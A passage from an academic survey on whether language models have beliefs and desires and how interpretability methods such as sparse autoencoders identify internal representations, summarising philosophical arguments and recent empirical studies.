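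- Answering a question is an action, and anything that acts has intentions.
- Anything that has intentions has the goal of carrying them out.
- Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

Cappelen and Dever argue that if ChatGPT correctly answers that Paris is the capital of France, and does equally well on similar questions, it knows and believes that Paris is the capital. On their view, it also intended to answer and had a goal in doing so. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", though it may differ from humans in many ways.

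They treat the links as good evidence, not as definitions. Finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is reason to think he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. Similarly, Block's lookup table shows that something could give sensible answers without thinking, but this possibility alone is no reason to think that ChatGPT does. Anyone who accepts that a chatbot answers questions but denies that it knows anything has to explain why it keeps getting the answers right.

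Many sceptics would deny the starting point, that chatbots understand questions. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at detecting minds. We hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a person for a mindless object, and they put our success rate well above 99%. They add that ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist, fooled people only briefly.

But we built up this record when almost everything that could hold a conversation was human. A person who treated fluent conversation as the sign of a mind would have been right nearly every time, but could still be wrong about language models. Cappelen and Dever anticipate this worry and point out that we readily attribute mental states to fictional creatures with very different bodies. That doesn't show we would be right about such creatures if we met them, because authors decide which of their characters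 have minds. Our impression that a chatbot understands us is some evidence that it does, but the 99% figure is little guide to how strong that evidence is.

### Dispositions to act

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world internally, but they don't think this is enough for belief. They quote Stalnaker, who treats belief and desire as a pair of dispositions to act. On that view, a system could represent a great deal about the world and still have neither belief nor desire, if its behaviour was too disorganised to serve any goals.

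One reason to doubt that language models have beliefs and desires is that they can only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control robots, and that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT made more generous offers after playing the responder. A later version, based on GPT-4, accepted a smaller share as responder after playing the proposer.

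Coding agents are better evidence that language models have beliefs and desires. They divide a task into steps, write code, run tests and change their plans when something fails. A natural explanation is that an agent believes the code has a certain bug, wants to meet the user's specification and intends to fix the bug first.

Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training may produce a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt. The first two seem less serious, since employees also pursue goals that other people set, and someone with severe amnesia still has beliefs. The third is related to what they consider potentially the most serious threat, that a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. They leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, and suggest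 testing whether a model's strategies in games stay the same when the prompt changes.

### Quasi-beliefs

We can also describe a model's behaviour in these terms without deciding whether it has real beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls the systems we talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief. Chalmers calls this quasi-interpretivism. It defines a new term, so it doesn't conflict with any theory of belief. An interpretationist may think the chatbot's quasi-belief about Lu is a real belief, and someone who thinks belief requires consciousness may disagree, but both can use the quasi-belief to predict what the chatbot will write next.

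Chalmers attributes these quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity tied to a conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On his view, if one model is playing chess with one user and writing poetry with another, there are two quasi-agents, and only one of them has the quasi-desire to win at chess.

### Fitting utilities to choices

The examples so far rely on our sense of what makes a reply intelligible. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used statistics instead. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders.

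They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a normal distribution. Outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. If both variances are 2, this falls to Φ(0.5), or about 69%.

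Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence in several ways. They looked at how consistently a model favoured one outcome when they repeated a question or changed the order of the options. They counted cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. They also checked how well the fitted utilities predicted choices they had not used for fitting.

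All three measures improved with scale. The largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time. Larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility, valuing a gamble such as a 50% chance of $100 at nearly the average of its possible outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

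The researchers also trained probes to predict an outcome's average utility and variance from a model's activations as it read the outcome's description. In larger models, these predictions accounted for the models' choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the models use it when they choose.

Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

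An interpretationist would want to know more before agreeing. Choices depend on beliefs as well as desires, so the fitted utilities may partly reflect what a model expects each outcome to lead to. A low rate of cycles is also less impressive when the outcomes are very different, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact, because ranking them consistently doesn't require a subtle value system.

### One ordering or several?

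Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven open-weight models harder comparisons. Two sets asked which of two people a runaway car should hit and which of two jokes was funnier, and two factual sets asked about the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. They tested whether the models' choices followed a rule that holds whenever choices come from a single ordering plus the same kind of random noise for every item. Under this rule, if a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

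The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the prompt and option order stayed the same. One model, gpt-oss-20b, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent orderings and uses one for each answer. Mixing these orderings can produce cycles, just as majority voting can among people who each have consistent preferences.

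This result doesn't directly refute the statistical model in *Utility Engineering*, which allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others. Suppose two outcomes have fixed utilities of 2 and 1, and a third has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The first always beats the second but beats the third only 58% of the time, which breaks the rule even though there is only one ordering. But the model can't produce the cycle with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time.

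It is less clear that the several orderings represent different values. For OLMo 3 7B, the best fit used the equivalent of almost five orderings of cities by population, which can hardly reflect different moral outlooks. Some models also needed only one ordering. Gemma 4 31B, for example, was consistent enough on the car dilemmas to need only one, while the human data required the equivalent of two or three.

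### From choices to actions

If a model really wants something, this should affect more than its answers to questions about what it wants. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the earlier procedure and again found coherent preferences. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had earlier ranked that outcome either high or low. A panel of three language models compared the entries without seeing the promises.

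| What differed between the prompts | Expected winner | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort or none | Plea for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | None predicted | Harmful outcome won 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the work, although the models could clearly produce better work when asked. Perhaps they didn't believe the promise, in which case their attitudes could still explain their behaviour, since people don't work harder for a prize they don't expect. But the harmful outcomes did make the work worse, so the consequences described in the prompt had some effect on the models.

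Other studies have mixed results. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models persist longer at a task leading to a donation for some recipients than for others. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues' finding that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models seemed to care more about their partners' payoffs and the environment when answering standard preference questions than when playing strategic games.

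Models' stated beliefs and values are also an imperfect guide to their actions. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models often endorsed an opinion or ethical principle and then chose actions that conflicted with it. People do this too, but an interpreter has to decide whether the words or the actions better reveal the attitude. The fitted utilities are good summaries of how models answer a particular kind of question, but they don't yet explain enough other behaviour to count as desires in Lewis's sense.

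### When the prompt changes the answer

Mazeika and colleagues found that typing errors, different option labels, translation into six other languages and long passages of computer code hardly affected the utilities of the two models they tested. Assigning a persona had a much larger effect. When they told a model to answer as different politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites other studies in which personas substantially changed models' preferences.

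Less explicit cues also affect models' choices. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure as when it suggested buying for practical reasons. Similar cues affect people, so this variation is compatible with having desires. Variation caused by details irrelevant to the choice is harder to make sense of. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' investment choices were coherent about risk and return but also varied with economically irrelevant features.

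The same problem affects models' judgements about other people's preferences. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for such judgements about a person and found that no single utility function could reproduce them faithfully.

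Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the objection from instability. One is that each conversation involves a different agent, much as Chalmers proposes. This can explain why a model wants to win at chess in one conversation and has no interest in chess in another. But it makes attributing desires less useful, because what we learn about one agent may not help us predict the next. It also doesn't easily explain the cycles that Chawla and colleagues found, since these appeared even when the prompt stayed the same.

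The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and may not believe everything it says. That could explain the personas, because an actor also gives different answers when playing Trump than when playing Sanders. However, almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone. The hypothesis is useful only if we can use it to predict what a model will do, for instance that it will agree with a user who is clearly wrong.

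Some models also pick the option labelled A, or the one labelled B, whenever they have no clear preference. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over both orders of the options turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which they found made the fitted utilities more accurate. But averaging would also help if the models simply had a bias towards one letter, so the improvement doesn't show that the models are indifferent.

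### Too many minds

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that if being interpretable is enough for having mental states, we will attribute them to too many artificial systems. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, makes a similar complaint about quasi-desires. ELIZA kept asking users about themselves, so we could say it quasi-desired to know more about them. Congdon thinks the difference between ELIZA and a language model is more than a matter of degree, and that we will eventually have to decide which systems have real beliefs.

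Interpretationists can reply that attributing beliefs has to explain a system's behaviour better than rival explanations do. Lederman and Mahowald say that treating ELIZA as a lookup table predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than attributing beliefs does. No comparably simple account of a language model is available. They are also willing to attribute beliefs to simple creatures. Many philosophers think that spiders and fish have beliefs, and having beliefs doesn't imply being conscious or especially intelligent.

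This reply excludes ELIZA, but it makes having beliefs depend on how easy other explanations are to use. A being that could calculate a model's output from its weights, and our behavior from our brains, as easily as we follow ELIZA's rules would not need to attribute beliefs to the model or to us. An interpretationist therefore has to say either that "easy to use" means easy for creatures like us or, with Dennett, that belief attributions describe real patterns whether or not anyone needs them to make predictions.

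### "Just" predicting the next word

Sceptics often say that a language model is just a next-word predictor. Cappelen and Dever reply that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Goldstein and Levinstein add that learning about the world may be a good way to predict text. For example, predicting the next word in a physics textbook is easier if you know some physics.

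A more careful sceptic might say that word prediction fully explains what the model does. Cappelen and Dever think this argument fails too. If what the model does includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that it understands, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed what they were trying to prove. But the sceptic can avoid both problems by describing the behaviour only as producing certain strings of text, and arguing that beliefs add nothing to the explanation. This is how we argue that ELIZA has no beliefs. The better reply is that we can't predict what a model will write about Lu just from knowing that it predicts words, but we can if we attribute beliefs to it.

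The philosopher Alex Grzankowski has a different objection. In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, he criticises Microsoft researchers who concluded from GPT-4's performance on a wide range of tasks that it showed signs of general intelligence. Grzankowski argues that black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs, provide the wrong kind of evidence because, as Block also argued, whether a system understands something depends on how it produces its answers. He therefore thinks researchers should study the system's internal representations and algorithms.

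Cappelen and Dever would point out that we learn about other people's minds without examining their brains. But other people's brains resemble ours, which gives us some reason to think that similar processes produce similar behaviour. We have no such reason for language models, and their training on vast amounts of human writing could also explain why they sound like us.

Behaviour can still be evidence about the process behind it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening from the training data. The network played just as well in those games as in the others, so it could not have been relying only on memorised games, though the test doesn't show what else it was doing.

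## Which internal unit carries content: neurons, directions or learned features

Researchers working bottom-up on a network, such as the Othello network, must first choose the vehicles, the internal items that will carry the contents. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, and nothing in the list marks where one representation ends and another begins. The natural first choice is the neuron, since each number belongs to one. Many researchers have since moved from neurons to directions, and then to units that a second network learns to pick out.

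### One neuron, one meaning

Neuroscientists spent decades looking for the "preferred stimulus" of individual cells in the visual cortex. According to *Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2024), the dominant theory was that particular cells represent particular objects or people, such as one's grandmother. Researchers later reported a "Halle Berry" neuron in the human brain, and others found one in CLIP, an AI model that handles both images and text.

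Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made a strong case that some individual artificial neurons carry content. They studied neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves. When they generated images to activate such a neuron as strongly as possible, the images contained curves, as did the photographs that activated it most. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and a neuron for the next orientation began to respond. The incoming weights formed a recognisable procedure for detecting curves, and later neurons used the result to detect circles and other curved shapes. The researchers also set the weights by hand according to this procedure, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

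This is much better evidence than a correlation, because it covers both how the activity arises and what later stages do with it. But the same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these have something subtle in common and concluded that they don't. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

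Davies and Khakzar point out that large models have millions of neurons and that researchers have no accepted way to decide which ones matter for a given question.

Olah and colleagues therefore defined features as directions, of which single neurons are a special case. Colin and colleagues tested whether other directions are easier to understand than single neurons. They took 80 neurons from an image classifier and, for each one, used the 300 images that activated it most to find a direction that might separate out one of the things it responded to. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated either the neuron or the direction, along with nine that didn't, and chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. The 560 participants did better with directions than with neurons, especially in the deepest layers. Setting the activity along a direction to zero also changed the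 network's output more than silencing a neuron did, which suggests that directions also play an important role in the network's computation.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition would explain why neurons respond to unrelated things. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to store three features, say cats, cars and bridges. The network can give each feature a direction at 120 degrees to the other two:

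- cats: (1, 0)
- cars: (−1/2, √3/2)
- bridges: (−1/2, −√3/2)

The activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A later layer reads a feature by projecting the vector onto that feature's direction. If only the cat feature is present, with strength 1, the vector is (1, 0). The projections are then 1 for cats and −0.5 for both cars and bridges. ReLU removes this interference by setting negative values to zero, which leaves only the cat.

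| What the picture contains | Activation vector | Readings for cats, cars, bridges | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (1) | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat (1) and car (1) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Cat (1) and faint car (0.4) | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| Cat (1), car (1) and bridge (1) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are wrong when features occur together. A cat and a car in the same picture each read at half strength, a faint car beside a cat reads as absent, and a picture with all three features gives the same readings as an empty one. How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, only about 1% of the pictures with any feature have more than one. If each is present in half of all pictures, the figure is 57%.

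Real layers have many more neurons. In a layer of 4,096, two directions chosen at random typically interfere by only about 0.016. With 100 other features active at full strength, the total interference is about 0.16, which a slightly higher threshold can usually remove. With 10,000 active, it would be about 1.6, which is larger than the signal.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements on their own. The networks had to compress their inputs into a layer with fewer neurons than there were features, then reconstruct them. The output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the directions. When features were rare enough, the directions formed triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. The paper warns that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

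In the example with cats, cars and bridges, the first neuron's activity changes with all three features, so it is polysemantic. But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) fit into two dimensions without interfering, yet both neurons respond to both features.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store features as directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) separates two claims made under this name. The first is that every representation lies along a line. The second is that the whole activation vector is a sum of such representations, only a few of which are active at a time. Both claims would suit a bottom-up theory well, because each direction would be a separate vehicle and the sum would show which contents are present.

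### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features this way, researchers still have to find the directions without knowing in advance what the features are. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite each of the first network's activation vectors as a combination of a few directions from a long list.

It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector a and computes a much longer vector z, and the decoder uses z to compute â, an approximation of a:

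z = σ(Ea + b)

â = Dz + c

Here E and D are tables of weights, b and c are biases, and σ is an activation function such as ReLU. Each entry of z is the activation of one learned unit, called a latent, and each column of D is the direction that belongs to that latent. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise a loss:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty. S(z) is often the sum of the latents' activations, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. A popular variant, TopK, drops this penalty and keeps only the k most active latents for each input, setting the rest to zero.

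The example with three features shows how the penalty can pick out the right directions. A car gives the vector (−1/2, √3/2). An autoencoder with a latent for each feature's direction can rebuild this vector with one latent at strength 1, so its activations sum to 1. An autoencoder whose latents point along the axes needs two, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, which sum to 1.37. Both rebuild the vector perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the autoencoder that uses the features' directions.

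After training, researchers look at the texts that activate a latent most and describe what those texts have in common, or ask a language model to do so. An autoencoder can have many more latents than the layer has neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) studied autoencoders with up to 98,304 latents for a layer of GPT-2 Small whose vectors have 768 numbers. In the largest autoencoder, about 44 latents were active at a time.

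### The Golden Gate Bridge

The most famous latent comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024). The researchers trained three autoencoders, with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One latent was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese or Greek, and on pictures of it. When the researchers turned this latent up, Claude's answers began to focus on the bridge, whatever the question. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, called Golden Gate Claude.

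At the time this looked like a great success for the bottom-up approach. The latent responded to one thing across languages and media, and changing it had the effect its name suggested. But the name may overstate how closely the latent tracks the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the name describes the examples that activate the latent most strongly, while most of the time when the latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. If weak activations count, the latent either misrepresents its input most of the time or represents something broader than the bridge. Which of these is right depends on what determines a unit's content.

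Turning up a direction far enough to dominate every conversation shows that later layers respond to it, but not that the model normally relies on that direction alone to represent the bridge.

### Same data, different latents

Some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features, not just collect striking examples. With a complete list, they might be able to check that the model would never lie. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pointed out that this seems to assume there is one correct list to find.

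They tested this by training two autoencoders on the same layer of the same small language model, Pythia 160M, with the same text in the same order. The only difference was the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired up the latents of the two autoencoders so as to make the pairs as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if its encoder weights and decoder weights both picked out the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

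Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared across random seeds. For a larger autoencoder with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine seeds for the small model, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were interpretable, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding latents reduced it, so larger autoencoders don't seem to converge on a single set of latents. The overlap was higher for autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty than for TopK ones.

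The missing latents have at least two possible explanations. The model may have more features than one autoencoder can hold, so each run finds a different selection. Alternatively, the runs may describe the same activity in different terms. For example, rotating the triangle of directions for cats, cars and bridges by 60 degrees puts each new direction 60 degrees from its nearest old one. That is a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared, even though both sets of directions span the same plane.

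### Blue squares and Einstein

Leask and colleagues asked whether autoencoders of different sizes reveal the same basic units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

Researchers tested whether a smaller autoencoder's set of latents was complete by inserting latents from a larger one. Some improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions, so they must have carried information that it lacked. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Others made the reconstructions worse because they repeated information the smaller autoencoder already had. The researchers could use these to replace the smaller autoencoder's similar latents, and some resembled more than one.

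The sparsity penalty helps explain this. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes along separate, perpendicular directions. Six latents can describe all nine coloured shapes, using two for each. A blue square activates "blue" and "square" at strength 1, for a summed strength of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between those two directions can reconstruct the same vector at strength √2, about 1.41. An autoencoder with room for nine latents can therefore lower its loss by learning one for each combination, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

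To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. The second had 2,304 units, of which about four were active for each of the 49,152 directions. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, Germany and space, among others. The researchers gave a language model the descriptions of the units active for one direction and asked which of five directions they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

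This result counts against the claim that the latents are the basic units from which a network builds its other representations. It doesn't count against the weaker claim that the Einstein latent represents Einstein, since a unit can represent a person even if its direction is close to the directions for the person's nationality and profession. The parts aren't a definition, because one of Einstein's was for words beginning with a capital E, and the second autoencoder left about 45% of the variation among the directions unexplained. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several autoencoder sizes and using whichever suits the task.

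### Random networks

A latent that makes sense to a reader may still reveal little about what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described what activated each latent, then used only that description to judge whether the words marked in new passages were the ones that activated the latent.

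In many settings, trained and random networks had similar scores, especially for larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word entered the network as a new random vector. A random network still produces similar activity each time the same word appears, so an autoencoder can find latents that respond to single words. These latents are easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing. They represent words in the permissive sense, but no useful later processing depends on them.

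Trained and random networks differed in a way the averages did not show. In random networks, latents stayed tied to one or a few words at every depth, while in trained networks some latents in the later layers responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues argue that a high interpretability score alone is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model computes, though they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing about trained models.

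In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the autoencoder instead of the network. They kept either the latents' directions or the patterns that activated them fixed at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from random starting points. On two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these restricted autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted changes to the model's output.

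The restriction on movement requires each latent to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but a latent can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction. So an autoencoder of this kind could have learned quite a lot.

The same paper's artificial test is harder to dismiss because the true features were known. Each vector had 100 numbers and was built from a set of 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder all reproduced about 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed almost all the rare ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the method can work, but good reconstruction doesn't show that an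 autoencoder has found the true features.

### Days in a circle

The tests so far check whether autoencoders find the right directions, but Engels and colleagues questioned whether a single direction is always the right kind of unit. They define a feature as reducible if it splits into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, like breeds of dog. An irreducible feature needs several dimensions at once.

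They searched for these by grouping latents with similar directions and looking at the activity that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. If Monday is at angle zero on a circle of radius 1, its first coordinate is 1, and those of the other days are as follows:

| Days | First coordinate |
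|---|---|
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same position along this direction. A line at another angle could separate all seven days, but it would not preserve their circular arrangement. Adding two days rotates a day's position by 2/7 of a circle, or about 103 degrees, and calculating the new position requires both of the original coordinates.

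To see whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. They replaced the model's position for Monday on the circle with the calculated position for another day and set the rest of the activity at that word to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activity there. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 questions right, about as many as by guessing, so finding such a shape in a model's activations doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

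Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the circle mostly does not represent times between days, although "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activity partway towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train, whereas a push in a direction outside the circle changed the hour by one to two. Moving the activity around the circle at an early layer changed the model's behaviour little near each day and rapidly in between.

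Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days are more like seven separate states arranged in a circle. The circle then resembles the triangle of cats, cars and bridges, with seven features packed into two dimensions and only one active at a time. Each day interferes with its neighbours by about 0.62, so a threshold somewhat above that would tell them apart. But the order of the days still matters, because swapping Tuesday and Friday would break the arithmetic, while cats and cars could be swapped in the triangle without losing anything. The plane therefore also encodes how the days are related, which a list of seven directions leaves out.

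### Stable latents and shared subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the disagreement between seeds in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent from one run had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and relatively few lay in between. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the model, autoencoder size and matching rule were all different.

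Removing some of the stable latents from the reconstruction made GPT-2 much worse at predicting the next word, while removing four times as many unstable ones had only a modest effect. The researchers removed more unstable latents to make the comparison fair, because these are active less often. Descriptions of stable latents mentioned phrases more often, and word fragments far less often, than descriptions of unstable ones. Although individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across runs, together they covered much the same subspace each time.

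Stability still depends heavily on how researchers set up the autoencoder. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 64% of latents were stable when 64 could be active at a time, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. Better methods may help. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, explain mathematically why ordinary autoencoders are unstable and describe small changes to their design and training that make them more stable and more accurate.

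But a method can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders mainly found the most common features, which are also the most likely to recur across runs. The loss for blue squares would favour combined latents whatever the seed. The effect on next-word prediction is better evidence that the stable latents capture something GPT-2 uses, but a combined latent for blue squares would have such an effect too.

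Sparse autoencoders remain useful for exploring a model and suggesting hypotheses, but they have not produced a complete list of any large model's units. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than other methods on practical tasks. Some researchers now look for units in a network's weights instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), for example, breaks the weights into parts.

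Choosing a vehicle requires some of the judgement that the bottom-up approach was supposed to avoid. If two autoencoders divide the same plane into different directions, and both divisions make sense, an investigator has to decide which division to assign contents to, much as a top-down interpreter has to decide between Ann and Cara. The investigator could instead treat the whole plane as the vehicle, which would fit Gerasimov and colleagues' results and the circle of days. But such a plane has several contents at once, so the investigator would have to give up the idea of one unit per content from the start.

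## What fixes the content of an internal unit

Suppose an image classifier has a unit that is active whenever a picture shows a cat. If every cat-shaped thing in the training pictures was a cat, the unit is an equally reliable sign of cats and of cat-shaped things, and it could represent either. Williams and colleagues use examples like this to introduce what philosophers call a theory of content, an account of what makes a vehicle, such as this unit, represent one thing and not another. Such a theory might be based on what the unit correlates with, what it causes, what training shaped it to do, or how its activity relates to activity in the rest of the network.

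### Correlation

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that if representing something is just carrying information about it, there is no special obstacle to language models representing the world, and probes are a good way to find out what they represent.

A unit carries information about too many things for that information alone to fix its content. Landau and Keren explain the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version of this problem, which he called the disjunction problem. A brain state that occurs when we see dogs also correlates with a certain pattern of light and a certain image on the retina. In bad light, a horse might cause it too. We want to say that the state then misrepresents the horse as a dog. But the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in bad light", and if that is its content,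 there is no mistake.

The same thing happens with the cat unit. We can measure information in bits, where the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries one bit. Suppose we show the classifier 500 pictures of cats, 50 of toy cats and 450 of other things, and the unit is active only for the cats and the toys. From its activity we can tell exactly which pictures contain something cat-shaped, which gives us 0.99 bits. We get only 0.76 bits about which pictures contain a cat, because the unit is also active for the toys. If the unit represents whatever it carries the most information about, it represents cat-shaped things, and its response to the toys was not a mistake.

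Under Fred Dretske's influential definition of information, a state can carry the information that a cat is present only if a cat really is present. Goldstein and Levinstein note that representing something therefore can't require carrying information in this sense, because misrepresentation would then be impossible.

### Harding's tests

Most philosophers respond by adding conditions. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three that many theories share and turns them into tests that researchers can apply to a network. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets these criteria:

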